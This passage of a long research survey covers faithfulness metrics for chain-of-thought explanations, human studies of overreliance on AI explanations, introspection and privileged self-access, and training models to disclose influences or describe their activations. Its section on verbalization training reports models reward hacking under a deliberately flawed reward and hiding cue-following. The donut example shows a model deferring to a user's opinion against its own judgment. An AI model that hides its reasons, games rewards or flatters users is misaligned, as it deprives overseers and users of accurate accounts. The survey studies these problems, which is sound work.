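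Scores can also rise together for reasons unrelated to faithfulness. On OpenBookQA, one of the two datasets, training raised accuracy by 6 to 8 points on average. Most of the contextual metrics measure how much probability the answer loses when the reasoning is damaged, and that probability can fall further when the model is more confident to begin with. Sun and colleagues claim only to have measured how far the metrics agree, not whether any of them is valid.

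### Tasks that reveal the steps

For some tasks, the output shows what the model must have computed. Suppose, for example, that a model can decode a message with either of two keys, and each key gives a different text. The output then shows which key the model used, and we can compare this with its explanation. Gur-Arieh, Marasović and Geva (2026), in *Faithfulness Metrics Don't Measure Faithfulness*, used this principle to build the BonaFide benchmark. It has 3,066 chains of thought from 10 models on 13 tasks, with labels for whole chains and for individual steps.

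The results are AUROC scores, which give the chance that a randomly chosen faithful text gets a higher score than a randomly chosen unfaithful one. As with causal diagnosticity, guessing gives 0.5. Most metrics scored close to that, were heavily biased towards one verdict, and did worse on longer chains. The best metric for whole chains reached 0.70, and a different one reached 0.59 for individual steps. Neither worked well at the other level, and both needed a lot of computation.

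This is stronger evidence against the metrics than the planted facts, because the researchers didn't have to insert a reason and hope that the model used it. But it covers only tasks whose output reveals the computation, which most questions people ask a model don't do. In another benchmark, *FaithCoT-Bench* (Shen and colleagues, 2026), eleven methods had more trouble detecting unfaithful reasoning in more advanced models and in subjects that require a lot of knowledge.

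Young takes the disagreement between methods of detecting acknowledged cues as evidence for a more radical conclusion, that faithfulness is not an objective, measurable property of a model. That doesn't follow, because the methods may only define acknowledgement differently. BonaFide's labels suggest that, for some tasks at least, there is a fact about which steps the model took and that most metrics fail to detect it.

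Developers face the same problem when they write system cards, the reports they publish about a new model's abilities and risks. In its 2025 card for Claude Sonnet 4.5, Anthropic reported that it had no viable dedicated evaluation of reasoning faithfulness, and the 2026 benchmarks support that caution. A developer can still report how often a model acknowledges a particular cue, as long as the card describes the cue and the rule for counting an acknowledgement. Claiming that one model is generally more faithful than another would require a metric that works across tasks, and none of the metrics tested here does.

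## Whether explanations help people

Researchers can measure how useful an explanation is by comparing how well people do a task with and without it. The result depends on the task. People who use a model mostly have to decide whether to accept its answer, while people who test or supervise one may want to predict what it will do next.

### Agreeing more without deciding better

Suppose an AI answers questions that have two possible answers, and a person either accepts each answer or picks the other one. The AI is right 80% of the time. Without explanations, the person accepts 85% of its right answers and 50% of its wrong ones. With explanations, these rates rise to 90% and 70%. Out of 100 questions, that gives:

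| | Without explanations | With explanations |
|---|---|---|
| Right answers accepted (out of 80) | 68 | 72 |
| Wrong answers accepted (out of 20) | 10 | 14 |
| All answers accepted | 78 | 86 |
| Correct decisions | 78 | 78 |

The explanations lead the person to four new correct decisions and four new mistakes, so accuracy stays at 78% even though the person agrees with the AI more often. The person would have reached 80% by accepting every AI answer without reading it.

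Let $a$ be the AI's accuracy, and $r$ and $w$ the rates at which people accept its right and wrong answers. Then the accuracy of their decisions is

$$a\,r + (1-a)(1-w),$$

and explanations raise it only if $a\,\Delta r > (1-a)\,\Delta w$. With an AI that is right 95% of the time, the same changes in acceptance would raise accuracy by 3.75 points. With one that is right 60% of the time, they would lower it by 5. In each case the person has become worse at telling right answers from wrong ones, because the gap between the two acceptance rates has shrunk from 35 points to 20. A study should therefore report both rates. Researchers call the acceptance of wrong answers overreliance.

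### Checking claims with ChatGPT

Si, Goyal and colleagues (2023) found something similar in *Large Language Models Help Humans Verify Truthfulness*. They asked 80 crowdworkers to check 20 claims each, half of them true. Other people had written the claims from Wikipedia articles to fool readers. Each of five groups saw different material alongside the claims. ChatGPT (GPT-3.5) wrote the explanations from the same ten Wikipedia passages that some groups could read.

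| What people saw | Accuracy when ChatGPT's explanation was right | Accuracy when it was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Only the claim | 61% | 49% |
| Ten passages | 79% | 54% |
| ChatGPT's explanation | 87% | 35% |
| The explanation and the passages | 87% | 43% |
| ChatGPT's arguments for both sides | 73% | 56% |

Overall, explanations raised people's accuracy from 59% to 74%, about as much as the passages did (73%), and people took 1.0 minutes per claim with explanations, compared with 2.5 with passages. But ChatGPT's verdicts were right 78% of the time, so people would have done slightly better by copying them. When ChatGPT was wrong, people accepted its verdict 65% of the time.

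When people did reject a wrong explanation, the most common reason was that it contradicted itself. For example, ChatGPT labeled false the true claim that the judge Charles Evans Hughes died in Massachusetts and was buried in New York. Yet its explanation gave his place of death as Osterville, Massachusetts, and his burial place as the Bronx. Newer models probably make fewer such mistakes, which would leave readers with fewer clues that an explanation is wrong.

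Showing people ChatGPT's arguments for and against a claim reduced overreliance, but it also made them doubt ChatGPT when it was right. A model can argue well for a false claim by inventing a fact. For example, one claim ranked the baseball manager Joe Torre third in career wins. ChatGPT's argument for the claim repeated this, while its argument against correctly ranked him fifth. A reader without the passages could not tell which was right.

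No group saw ChatGPT's verdict without its reasons, so the study doesn't show how much of the overreliance came from the explanation and how much from being told an answer.

### Explanations next to the evidence

In *Show me the evidence*, Warren, Shklovski and colleagues (2026) gave 208 crowdworkers eight claims from fact-checking websites, each with a verdict from the language model Qwen2.5-14B and the model's certainty as a percentage. Half of the verdicts were wrong. One group also got an explanation of the verdict, another got an explanation of the model's uncertainty, and a control group got only a sentence restating the verdict and the percentage. Everyone could click to open the two documents behind each verdict.

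In early trials, the researchers asked people whether each claim was true. People tended to read the documents and ignore the AI, so the researchers changed the choice to "use AI prediction" or "do more research" and set a limit of five minutes per claim. So the study measures reliance on the AI and can't show whether people would have judged the claims correctly. The third row of the table follows from the first two if we count "do more research" as the right choice whenever the AI's verdict was wrong.

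| | Uncertainty explained | Verdict explained | No explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Used right verdicts | 71.4% | 76.1% | 72.8% |
| Used wrong verdicts | 32.1% | 39.5% | 35.5% |
| Appropriate choices | 69.6% | 68.3% | 68.7% |
| People who opened every document | 55% | 57% | 83% |
| Confidence in own decision (1–7) | 5.78 | 5.70 | 5.78 |
| Helpfulness of explanations (1–5) | 3.80 | 3.88 | 3.32 |

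The explanations had no statistically significant effect on reliance or confidence. A separate test of overreliance, in the version of the study that Sun reprints, found no difference either. The researchers planned for enough participants to detect a medium-sized effect, so they could have missed a small one. The explanations may have saved some effort, since people who had them opened fewer documents and chose about as well as people who didn't.

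Warren and colleagues suggest that access to the evidence kept people from overrelying on the explanations. All but three of the 208 participants opened at least one document, whereas people in earlier studies clicked on links to sources only 10% to 28% of the time. One participant wrote that reading the explanations sometimes revealed errors in the AI's logic. But every group had the evidence, so the experiment didn't test whether having it made a difference. In the study by Si and colleagues, people who had both the passages and a wrong explanation still accepted the wrong verdict 57% of the time. They had ten passages to read, averaging 188 words each, which may have discouraged them from checking.

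### When checking is cheap

*In Search of Verifiability* (Fok and Weld, 2023) argues that an explanation's value depends on whether it helps a person verify the AI's answer. It notes that without such help, explanations tend to make people trust the AI whether or not it is right. This trust can still improve decisions if the AI is better at the task than the person, but then the person adds little. The two together can do better than either alone only if the person catches some of the AI's mistakes.

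In practice, an explanation helps if checking it takes less work than redoing the task. For example, finding six consecutive primes with a given product is hard, but anyone with a calculator can check an answer by multiplying the primes together. ChatGPT's explanations of Wikipedia claims did not meet this criterion, because people could check them only by doing the whole task themselves. Reading an explanation alone took a minute, but reading it with the passages took 2.7 minutes per claim, slightly longer than reading the passages alone.

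Readers can partly check an explanation that quotes a particular document. One of the claims examined in the fact-checking study by Warren and colleagues is that a windmill could spin until it falls apart without generating as much energy as it took to build. The explanation of the verdict "false" says that the claim distorts a quotation, and that according to the original text, a windmill on a good site could generate that much energy in three years or less. A reader can look for that sentence in the document. Finding it confirms the quotation but doesn't show whether the quotation is selective.

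### Explaining why the model is uncertain

A model could also tell people which of its answers deserve a check. A percentage does this in a crude way, but it doesn't tell the reader where to look. Sun, Warren and colleagues (2025), in *Explaining Sources of Uncertainty in Automated Fact-Checking*, therefore developed a method called CLUE, which produces explanations of a model's uncertainty. It starts from the probabilities that the model gives to the labels "supports", "refutes" and "neutral", and computes their entropy,

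$$u(x) = -\sum_y P(y \mid x) \log P(y \mid x),$$

which is zero if one label has all the probability and highest if the three are equally likely. CLUE then looks for pairs of phrases in the claim and the documents that the model's attention connects strongly. Another language model labels each pair as agreeing, disagreeing or unrelated. Finally, the original model receives the three most important pairs and writes an explanation of how they affect its certainty.

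The model called the windmill claim false with only 31% certainty. One document's headline denied that a professor had said a windmill will "never generate" the energy invested in it. The uncertainty explanation first cites this headline as contradicting the claim, then cites part of it, without the denial, as agreeing with the claim. If the model did respond to the fragment this way, the explanation is faithful and exposes a mistake. But a reader who doesn't expect the model to make such a mistake would find the explanation baffling, and some participants did call these explanations contradictory.

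Sun and colleagues had 12 people rank three explanations for each of 40 claims, one from ordinary prompting and two from different versions of CLUE. A CLUE explanation came first for helpfulness 73% of the time and for overall quality 68% of the time. Since two of the three explanations came from CLUE, random rankings would have put one of them first 67% of the time, so the preference is slight at best. The researchers didn't test whether the explanations help people find errors.

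In the fact-checking experiment, information about uncertainty had little chance to help people, because the researchers had chosen claims so that high-certainty verdicts were wrong as often as low-certainty ones. People used 62.6% of the high-certainty verdicts and 46.5% of the low-certainty ones, so they paid attention to the percentage. In everyday use, a certainty score helps if the model is wrong more often when it is less certain. An explanation of the uncertainty could then also show where the conflict lies. None of these studies has yet shown that people make better decisions as a result.

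### Predicting what the model will do next

*Evaluating Explainable AI* (Hase and Bansal, 2020) reports an early controlled test of whether explanations help people predict a model's behavior. The participants were undergraduates with some training in computer science or statistics. The models classified film reviews as positive or negative and people's incomes as above or below $50,000. The explanations included LIME's lists of influential words or features, similar past examples, and small changes that would reverse the output, but none were free text.

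In one test, people studied 16 examples with the model's outputs and then predicted its outputs on new inputs. They then studied the same examples with explanations and predicted again. In the other test, people saw an input and the model's output and predicted its output on an altered version of the input, first without an explanation and then with one. The researchers balanced the data so that people couldn't succeed by guessing the correct label.

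Across both tests, LIME raised average accuracy on the income data by 11 points, from about 71%. The method based on similar examples raised accuracy on altered inputs by 9.5 points, from about 63%. These were the only statistically significant gains in 20 comparisons, and chance alone would produce about one. Most margins of error were around nine points either way, so the study could have missed real benefits.

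Two of the film reviews show what people need from an explanation in this task. The model rated "Pretty much sucks, but has a funny moment or two" as positive, and LIME attributed this to "funny" and "moment". Both words survived in the altered review, so people could infer that the rating would stay the same, and five of six predictions were correct, up from three. For another review, an explanation gave the word "bittersweet" as sufficient for a positive rating. The altered version had "teary" instead, and people can't infer from a word being sufficient how the model will rate a review without it.

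Hong and Roth tested free-text explanations on 28 volunteers, mostly frequent users of language models. The volunteers saw a yes-or-no question with GPT-4's answer and predicted how GPT-4 would answer a related question. They then predicted again with GPT-4's explanation shown. Accuracy rose from 61.4% to 63.4%, or 14 more correct predictions out of 700, which could easily be chance. Average confidence rose much more clearly, from 3.21 to 4.38 on a five-point scale, though some of this increase may come from practice, since everyone saw the explanations second.

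People did worst when the new question changed a premise of the old one. They predicted 36% of these answers correctly without explanations and 40% with them, both worse than a coin toss. In one example, GPT-4's answer is that Dustin Hoffman's Oscars can't replace bowling pins. In the new question, someone has given the Oscars the size, shape and weight of pins. The explanation mentions shape and weight, but also the purpose of an Oscar and the damage it would suffer. To predict the new answer, the reader needs to know which reason was decisive, and the explanation doesn't show this.

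Explanations can also draw attention to the wrong detail. Hong and Roth describe a participant who abandoned a correct prediction because of a plausible detail that didn't determine the answer. The participant had read a comparison between mail carriers and more dangerous jobs, and inferred that GPT-4 would call police officers' work dangerous.

### Satisfaction and performance

In the fact-checking study, people rated both kinds of explanation as more helpful than the control text, but their choices were about equally good in all three groups. People seem to have been rating the verdict, at least in part. The control text contained no reasons, yet they rated its usefulness 5.2 out of 7 on average when the verdict was right and 4.2 when it was wrong.

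Hase and Bansal compared ratings with performance more directly. Participants rated how well each explanation showed the reasons for the model's output, then predicted the model's output on an altered input. For the film reviews, one extra point on the seven-point scale was associated with a change in accuracy between −2.9 and +5.2 percentage points. This range allows for a modest relationship but doesn't support using ratings in place of a performance test. The combination of several methods was among the best rated but didn't clearly improve people's predictions.

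Ratings show whether people like an explanation and may be willing to read it, which matters for a product. But proxy scores are only weakly linked to users' opinions, and those opinions are themselves a poor guide to how well people perform.

### Machine judges in place of people

Performance tests with people are slow and expensive, so most recent studies of simulatability use language models to make the predictions. Hong and Roth compared people with two models, one weaker and one stronger, and found that the explanations helped both models far more than they helped people.

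Part of this difference comes from the scoring. The machine judges could decline to guess, which counted as a wrong answer, while people always had to choose. On one set of questions, a judge based on GPT-3.5 guessed 57% of the time without GPT-4's explanations and 91% of the time with them. Its overall accuracy rose from 48% to 81%, but its accuracy when it did guess rose only from 84% to 88%. If it had tossed a coin instead of declining, its overall accuracy would have risen from about 69% to 85%, about half the original gain. People's accuracy rose from 46% to 47% on a smaller sample of the same kind of question, so a large difference remains.

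The machine judges also made different predictions from people. The weaker judge matched the human participants' yes-or-no predictions about 60% of the time, with or without explanations, and the stronger judge about 57%. A more capable judge is therefore not necessarily a better substitute for a person. If both sides predict yes about half the time, 60% agreement corresponds to a kappa of only 0.2.

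Mayne and colleagues used only language models as simulators, so the gains they found with newer models show that the explanations contain information that helps some reader predict the model, but not that this reader could be a person. Machine judges are a reasonable way to discard explanations that help no reader, but estimating how much people benefit, how long they take or how confident they become requires human participants.

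## Training models to explain their own behavior

Human-written explanations can't teach a model to report its own reasons, but experiments on the model can provide some of the supervision it needs. Suppose researchers give a model a multiple-choice question that includes the line "Hint: A", and it answers A. When they delete the hint and ask again, it answers B. They can then train the model to say that its answer would change to B without the hint.

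If $x$ is the question with the cue and $x_{\setminus C}$ the same question without it, the training label is

$$e = \begin{cases} \text{"would change to } y(x_{\setminus C})\text{"} & \text{if } y(x_{\setminus C}) \neq y(x) \\ \text{"would not change"} & \text{otherwise.} \end{cases}$$

A program can produce thousands of these labels without anyone writing an explanation or even knowing the right answer to the question. The label is true of the model, except for errors caused by random variation in the model's answers, but it doesn't show how the model used the hint or what else affected the answer.

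### Privileged access

A model trained on such labels may learn only general patterns that any other model could also learn, such as that hints work better on hard questions. *Looking Inward* (Binder, Chua and colleagues, 2024) looked for knowledge that only the model itself has. It defines a model as having privileged access to a fact about itself if the model reports the fact correctly but a stronger model trained on the same data does not.

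The researchers asked models about the answers they would give to hypothetical prompts. A typical question gives the start of a sequence of animals and asks for the second character of the word the model would write next. The model had to reply without writing that word or reasoning in text. The researchers ran the actual prompt in a separate session to get the correct answer. They trained each model on 30,000 examples about itself and a second model on 30,000 examples of the same kind about the first. The table shows accuracy on datasets that neither model had trained on.

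| Model whose behavior is predicted | Predicting itself | Predicted by the other model |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 70B | 48.5% | 31.8% |
| GPT-4o | 49.4% | 36.6% |

Each model predicted itself better than the other model did, so the difference isn't simply that one was more capable. A lack of training data doesn't explain it either, since GPT-4o's accuracy at predicting Llama levelled off at about 35% after 10,000 examples. In another experiment, Binder and colleagues changed GPT-4o's behavior by training it on 1,000 answers from Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Its predictions about itself then matched its new behavior 35.4% of the time and its old behavior 21.7%, though it had seen no examples of predictions about the new behavior.

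Binder and colleagues suggest that a model does this by simulating itself. It works out internally what it would write, then identifies the second character. This would explain why the models failed to predict properties of longer outputs, such as the sentiment of a film review they would write. But a model that can predict its answer may still be unable to explain why it would give it. The advantage of self-prediction disappeared on the task closest to explanation, which was predicting whether a hint or a follow-up such as "Are you sure?" would change the answer. Llama predicted its own changes of answer with 74.5% accuracy, and GPT-4o predicted Llama's with 76.5%.

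The test also has a weakness, which *Language Models Fail to Introspect About Their Knowledge of Language* (2025) points out. A model may predict itself better than another model predicts it because the two differ in their training data or in what they learn easily. The swap experiment by Mayne and colleagues has the same weakness. Comparing the model with a near-copy of itself would be a fairer test.

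Other tests have found no advantage. In *Privileged Self-Access Matters for Introspection in AI*, Song, Lederman and colleagues (2025) asked models to infer their own temperature, the setting that controls how randomly they choose words. The models estimated their own temperature no better than they estimated other models', and simply asking for factual or crazy text shifted their estimates. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026), an overview of the field, calls the evidence for privileged access mixed.

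In earlier studies, models had learned to predict labels computed from their own activations, which suggested that they had access to their internal states. Singh, Linzen and Ravfogel (2026) tested this with a simpler control in *Can LLMs Introspect?* They trained small classifiers only on the representations of the input words, before the model had processed them in context, and these classifiers did as well as the models or better. On one task, Llama 3 70B had scored 46%, and a classifier given only two names from the prompt scored 50%. When the researchers used labels unrelated to the text's meaning, the models' accuracy fell almost to what they would get by always guessing the most common label.

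Singh and colleagues also argue that privileged access isn't enough for introspection in a strong sense, which requires a model to represent its own states as such. A model that simulates an answer and reads off a letter doesn't meet that standard. For explanations, the accuracy of the reports matters more than this distinction, but the distinction is a reason not to infer a general ability to introspect from success on one task.

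### Reporting how much each factor counts

Plunkett, Reddy and colleagues (2025), in *Self-Interpretability*, tested reports about the reasons for a choice. They invented 100 decision-makers, such as Macbeth shopping for a condo, and gave each one random weights between −100 and 100 for five attributes, such as ceiling height and natural light. Each decision-maker picks the option $o$ with the highest total

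$$\sum_{i=1}^{5} w_i\, o_i,$$

where $w_i$ is the weight of attribute $i$ and $o_i$ is the option's score on it. Since the weights are random, Macbeth may well prefer dark rooms and low ceilings, and common sense can't reveal this.

The researchers fine-tuned GPT-4o on 50 choices by each decision-maker, without showing it the weights. They then used new choices by the model to estimate the weights it had learned, and asked it in separate sessions how heavily it was weighing each attribute. The reported weights correlated with the learned ones at 0.54, compared with 0.10 for GPT-4o without the fine-tuning.

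Next, they trained the model to report the correct weights for half of the decision-makers and tested it on the other half. The correlation rose to 0.74, so the reports accounted for about 55% of the variation in the weights, up from 29%. GPT-4o-mini improved by a similar amount. The best result for people reporting their own weights is about 0.80, according to Plunkett and colleagues.

The training also improved reports about preferences that nobody had instilled, such as which cereal the model thinks Jean Valjean would choose. For GPT-4o, the correlation rose from 0.46 to 0.71. This result is more useful because developers want to know about preferences they didn't plan, but it is also harder to interpret. These preferences largely follow common sense, so the model may have become better at turning reasonable guesses into numbers. Training another model on the same reports would help to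 settle this, but Plunkett and colleagues compared only the same model before and after training. They don't claim that the models introspect, and they note that learning to use a weight may also create a tendency to report it.

### Training a model to admit to a cue

The models in these studies answered direct questions about themselves. In a chain of thought, a model has to mention what influenced it without being asked, and models often leave out planted cues. Turpin, Arditi and colleagues (2025), in *Teaching Models to Verbalize Reward Hacking in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, try to fix this before reinforcement learning makes it worse. They focus on reward hacking, in which a model earns reward in a way its developers didn't intend.

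Verbalization fine-tuning begins with questions that Llama 3.1 8B answers with and without a cue. If the cue changes the answer and the model's reasoning doesn't mention this, Claude Sonnet 4 lightly edits the reasoning from the version without the cue so that it acknowledges the cue and ends with the suggested answer. If the cue makes no difference, the model is trained on its ordinary reasoning. This stage uses two kinds of cue: black squares that mark an option, and a claim about the model's own earlier answer.

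The researchers then ran reinforcement learning with a deliberately flawed reward. In 90% of the questions, a cue pointed to a wrong answer and the model was rewarded for choosing it. The reward did not depend on whether the model admitted following the cue. The table shows the results for five kinds of cue that the first stage left out. For comparison, one model skipped the first stage, and another was trained to ignore cues.

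| First stage | Influence admitted before reinforcement learning | Admitted after | Hidden cue-following after, as a share of all responses |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 8% | 11% | 88% |
| Learning to ignore cues | 4% | 1% | 99% |
| Learning to admit cues | 43% | 94% | 6% |

The last column multiplies the share of responses that follow the cue by the share of those that don't admit it. By the end of training, all three models followed the cues at least 99% of the time, so the method made the bad behavior easier to see but didn't reduce it. Learning to ignore cues worked at first, but training with the flawed reward reversed the effect. Turpin and colleagues suggest that a model that already mentions cues can more easily follow them by reasoning about them openly, and that reinforcement learning then strengthens this behavior.

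The 94% is a disclosure rate, so it can't rule out false mentions of the cue. A model that follows cues 99% of the time could attribute every answer to the cue and nearly always be right. Hase and Potts therefore also train and score models on cases where the cue makes no difference.

### Counterfactual Simulation Training

Hase and Potts turn the simulation test into a training reward, in five steps:

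1. **Make pairs of inputs.** Either a program adds a cue to the original question, so that the changed question is the one without it, or a language model writes a related question. Of these related questions, they keep only those on which the simulator and the model would give different answers.
2. **Run the model on both.** This gives its reasoning $z$ and answer $y$ for the original question $x$, and its answer $y'$ to the changed question $x'$.
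3. **Score the reasoning.** The simulator $g$ sees everything except $y'$ and has to predict it. The score is 1 if $g(x, z, y, x') = y'$ and 0 otherwise. The simulator also predicts without $z$, to show whether the reasoning helped or misled it.
4. **Rewrite the failures.** An untrained copy of the model rewrites any reasoning that scored 0, with up to ten attempts to get a 1. If a cue changed the answer, the new version first argues for the answer the model gives without the cue, then states that it will follow the cue. The failed original becomes a bad example.
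5. **Train on good and bad examples.** The loss is
$$\mathcal{L} = -R \log p_\theta(z^+, y^+ \mid x) - \lambda R \log\!\left(1 - p_\theta(z^-, y^- \mid x) + \epsilon\right),$$
where $+$ marks good examples and $-$ bad ones, $\lambda$ is 0.4, and $\epsilon$ is a small number that keeps the logarithm finite. The weight $R$ is 5 if the reasoning turned a wrong prediction into a right one or the reverse.

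They repeat steps 2 to 5 for up to six rounds. To keep the model's behavior stable, they also train it on some of its own answers to the changed questions.

In one example, a woman has eaten the last donut, which her husband was saving for breakfast, and asks whether it was really a big deal. The prompt includes the user's opinion that the answer is no. Before training, GPT-OSS-120B answers no and argues that the offense is minor, without mentioning the user's opinion as a reason. After training, it writes that eating the donut was inconsiderate and that it would answer yes, but that it will adjust its response to agree with the user. It still answers no, which the method doesn't penalize as long as the model discloses its deference.

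For cues, Hase and Potts measure success with

$$\text{G-mean} = \sqrt{\text{recall} \times \text{specificity}},$$

where recall is the share of influential cues that the simulator detects and specificity is the share of harmless cues that it correctly dismisses. Reasoning that blames every answer on the cue would score zero. On four datasets, GPT-OSS-120B's score rose by 31 to 48 points. The headline figure of 35 points comes from MMLU, a broad set of exam questions. In a direct comparison, this method raised the score by 27 points and verbalization fine-tuning by 5.

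The 2-point gain on general questions is in plain accuracy, so it isn't directly comparable with the 35. It is also small, and better explanations account for only part of it. On SNLI, the reasoning raised the simulator's accuracy by 1.5 points before training and 2.4 points afterwards. On a set of questions about justice, it raised accuracy by 1.5 points before training and 3 points afterwards. On two other datasets, the simulator improved because the model's answers had become easier to predict, with or without the reasoning. There was no gain on MMLU.

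An SNLI example shows how training can improve an explanation. The premise describes a man with a backpack looking at white objects on the ground, and the hypothesis is that he is hiking. The model correctly answers that the hypothesis doesn't follow. Before training, it explains that he might be on a street. When the premise is changed to put him on a mountain trail, this explanation leads the simulator to expect a different answer, but the model's answer stays the same. After training, the model explains that he could just be standing there, which applies to both versions of the premise.

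A model's explanation can't mention every factor that a new question might change. Hase and Potts tested this by adding a cue only to the changed question, so the model had to say in advance how it would respond to a cue it hadn't seen. It learned to discuss a cue anyway but had to guess which one, and a remark about answer keys didn't help if the new question cited a professor.

### Explanations that keep up with the model

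Training on explanations can also change the behavior they describe. A label that was true of the model at the start may be false by the end, and a model that learned its labels perfectly would then be describing its former self. Guo, Ruis and colleagues (2026), in *Introspective Coupling*, reduce this drift by adding a second term to the loss:

$$\mathcal{L} = \mathbb{E}\left[-\log p_\theta(e \mid q)\right] + \lambda\, \mathbb{E}\left[\text{KL}\big(p_0(y \mid x) \,\|\, p_\theta(y \mid x)\big)\right].$$

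The first term trains the model to give explanation $e$ when asked how its answer would change without the cue (question $q$). The second, the behavioral regularizer, penalizes the model for answering ordinary questions differently from the original model $p_0$.

Some drift remains, and it allows a neat test. Take a new question with the hint "A":

| | Answer with hint | Answer without hint | True explanation |
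|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | A | B | Would change to B |
| Model after training | B | B | Would not change |

All the training labels came from the original model, so a trained model that had only learned to imitate them would output "would change to B". If it outputs "would not change", it is describing its current behavior. Self is the share of new questions on which the explanation matches the trained model's behavior, and Orig is the share on which it matches the original model's. Guo and colleagues call Self > Orig introspective coupling.

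Qwen3-8B showed the effect on all three tasks. When the two possible explanations disagreed, the model gave the one that fitted its current behavior 79% of the time for hints, 82% for moral judgments of Reddit posts told in the first or third person, and 63% for refusals that might depend on the user's stated role. Without the regularizer, the effect reversed. Four other models, including one with 32 billion parameters, also showed the effect for hints.

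Guo and colleagues tested whether the trained model had just become easier to explain. They trained a second copy of the original Qwen3-8B on the first model's answers and explanations. The second copy explained the first model correctly 78.5% of the time, while the first model explained itself correctly about 88% of the time. This is better evidence of privileged access than a comparison between Llama and GPT-4o, because the second copy started from the same parameters as the first model.

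The researchers also tested whether the model's answer and explanation depend on the same internal computation. They took two prompts with the same hint, one where removing the hint would change the answer and one where it wouldn't. They copied activations from one prompt to the other, one layer and word position at a time, and measured how much each copy shifted the answer and the explanation. The two shifts correlated at 0.89 across positions, compared with 0.53 in the model trained without the regularizer and 0.20 in the original model. So the parts of the computation that matter for the answer also tend to matter for the explanation. However, these correlations are for the answer the model gives with the hint, while the explanation has to state the answer it would give without the hint. Shifts in that second answer correlated with shifts in the explanation only when the researchers copied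 activations in one direction, and they don't know why.

### When the coupling appears

Guo and colleagues' main hypothesis is that coupling requires labels that agree well enough with the model's current behavior throughout training. They tested this by regenerating the labels at every step and making a fixed share of them wrong. Coupling appeared when at least 70% of the labels were right. At 60% or below, the explanations stopped matching either the current or the original model.

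This threshold was found with one model, one task and one setup. The learning rate, which controls how much each training step changes the parameters, was five times higher than usual because even many wrong labels did little damage at the usual rate. In another experiment, Qwen trained on labels from Llama 3.1 8B, which at the start matched Qwen's own labels only 53% of the time. Qwen's explanations still fitted its own behavior best, though their accuracy fell from 88% to 69%.

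The paper's appendices contain evidence against the hypothesis. At higher learning rates, the model drifted further from its labels, which should have weakened the coupling, but the gap between Self and Orig grew. Coupling also failed to appear when the researchers trained only a small set of added parameters, even though the model's behavior still drifted. They conclude that agreement can't be the only factor. Until someone identifies the other factors, developers can't assume that a model's explanations will still match its behavior after training, and will have to compare the two again.

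### Learning to explain or learning the test

Any score used as a training target is subject to Goodhart's law. Here explanations are scored against a fact about the model, so sounding convincing isn't enough to score well. But the model could still learn a formula that works only for the cues in its training data.

Results on new material suggest that the models learned more than a narrow formula. Hase and Potts trained on six cues, and the score on six others reached 81%. After training GPT-OSS-20B on MMLU alone, they found gains of 28 to 47 points on science questions, moral questions and medical exams.

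Guo and colleagues ran the most demanding test. They trained a model to explain its use of hints on real questions. In the same training, it learned to answer nonsense questions about things like the "sorvian crystal specimen", but saw no explanations for them. It then correctly explained 90.5% of its answers to those nonsense questions and 79.8% of its answers to new ones. On the new questions it almost always followed the hint, so it could have guessed that its answer would usually change without the hint. But it also had to name the option it would have picked instead. Those picks were spread almost evenly over four options, and the model could not have worked them out from common sense or the training labels.

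Other results suggest that models learn the specific test more than a general ability to explain themselves. Hase and Potts also tried dissuading cues, such as a comment that marks an option as incorrect. Qwen3-235B's score rose only from 53% to 57%, compared with a rise from 34% to 72% for persuading cues. The model had reached a perfect score on the training questions, and the test used the same dissuading cues with new questions, so it seems to have memorized the training examples. Training on cues also did not improve explanations for general questions, or vice versa. Binder and colleagues likewise found no consistent improvement on most other tests of self-knowledge.

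These methods therefore seem to teach a model to report the kinds of influence its training covered, including new instances of them. This is useful for known problems, such as deference to users. But the methods have not taught models to report every kind of influence on their answers, and an auditor also wants to know about the ones nobody thought to plant.

Training may also teach a model to hide its reasons. Plunkett and colleagues note that many researchers consider it unsafe to train advanced models directly on their chains of thought, because this could reward deception. Verbalization fine-tuning and Counterfactual Simulation Training both train on the chain of thought, though they reward disclosure. Plunkett and Guo and their colleagues instead ask for the explanation separately and do not train directly on the chain of thought.

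*Training LLMs for Honesty via Confessions* (Joglekar, Chen and colleagues, 2025) also separates the reward for an honest report from the reward for the answer. If admitting a shortcut doesn't lower the reward for the answer, the model has less incentive to conceal it. But someone or something still has to judge whether the report is honest, and if nobody suspects a motive, researchers don't know what to delete from the prompt to check for it.

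## Describing a model's internal activations in words

Some explanations describe a model's activations instead of predicting how its answers would change. For example, a description might be that a model writing a couplet plans to rhyme with "rabbit" before it starts the second line. Annotators can't write such descriptions, because nobody can tell what several thousand numbers mean by reading them, so researchers need another way to train models to produce the descriptions and to test them.

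### One unit at a time

The simplest thing to describe is a single neuron, which is one number that the model computes anew at each word. Bills, Cammarata and colleagues (2023), in *Language models can explain neurons in language models*, had GPT-4 describe the neurons of GPT-2. GPT-4 sees passages with the neuron's value at each word and writes a short description of what the neuron responds to. A simulator, which is also a language model, then gets only the description and predicts the neuron's value at each word of a test passage. The score of a description $E$ is the correlation

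$$\text{score}(E) = \text{corr}_t\big(a_t,\ \hat a_t(E)\big),$$

where $a_t$ is the real value at word $t$ and $\hat a_t(E)$ is the predicted one.

When OpenAI published the work, it acknowledged that the vast majority of the descriptions scored poorly and that GPT-4 wrote worse ones than people did. The score also penalizes overly broad descriptions only lightly. The research group EleutherAI gives the example of a unit that responds to "stop" only after "don't" or "won't". If a 1,000-word passage contained "stop" ten times, eight of them after "don't" or "won't", the description "the word 'stop'" would score 0.89, even though it leaves out the condition.

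A high correlation also doesn't show that the model uses the neuron in the way described. *Rigorously Assessing Natural Language Explanations of Neurons* (2023) applied two stricter tests to GPT-4's descriptions. The first checks whether the neuron responds to all text about the concept and no other text. The second checks whether the neuron has a causal role in how the model handles the concept. Even the most confident descriptions had high error rates, and the neurons had little or no causal effect of the kind described.

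### Training a model to write the descriptions

A single neuron often responds to several unrelated things, so later work mostly describes features instead. A sparse autoencoder is a network trained to rebuild each activation as a weighted sum of a few directions from a large learned set. Each direction is a feature, and a language model can describe it the same way it describes a neuron.

Li, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *Training Language Models to Explain Their Own Computations*, used existing interpretability methods to produce training labels for three types of question:

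- **Feature descriptions:** what kind of input activates this feature? The labels are existing machine-written descriptions.
- **Activation patching:** how would the output change if some activations came from another prompt? For "Paris is the capital of", the researchers copy in activations from "Rome is the capital of" and record whether the model now answers "Italy".
- **Input ablation:** how would the answer change without part of the input? The labels come from deleting a line such as "Hint: A", as in the previous section.

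The explainer model learns to answer questions about the target model, which stays fixed. To ask about a feature, the researchers insert its vector into the explainer's prompt in place of a word.

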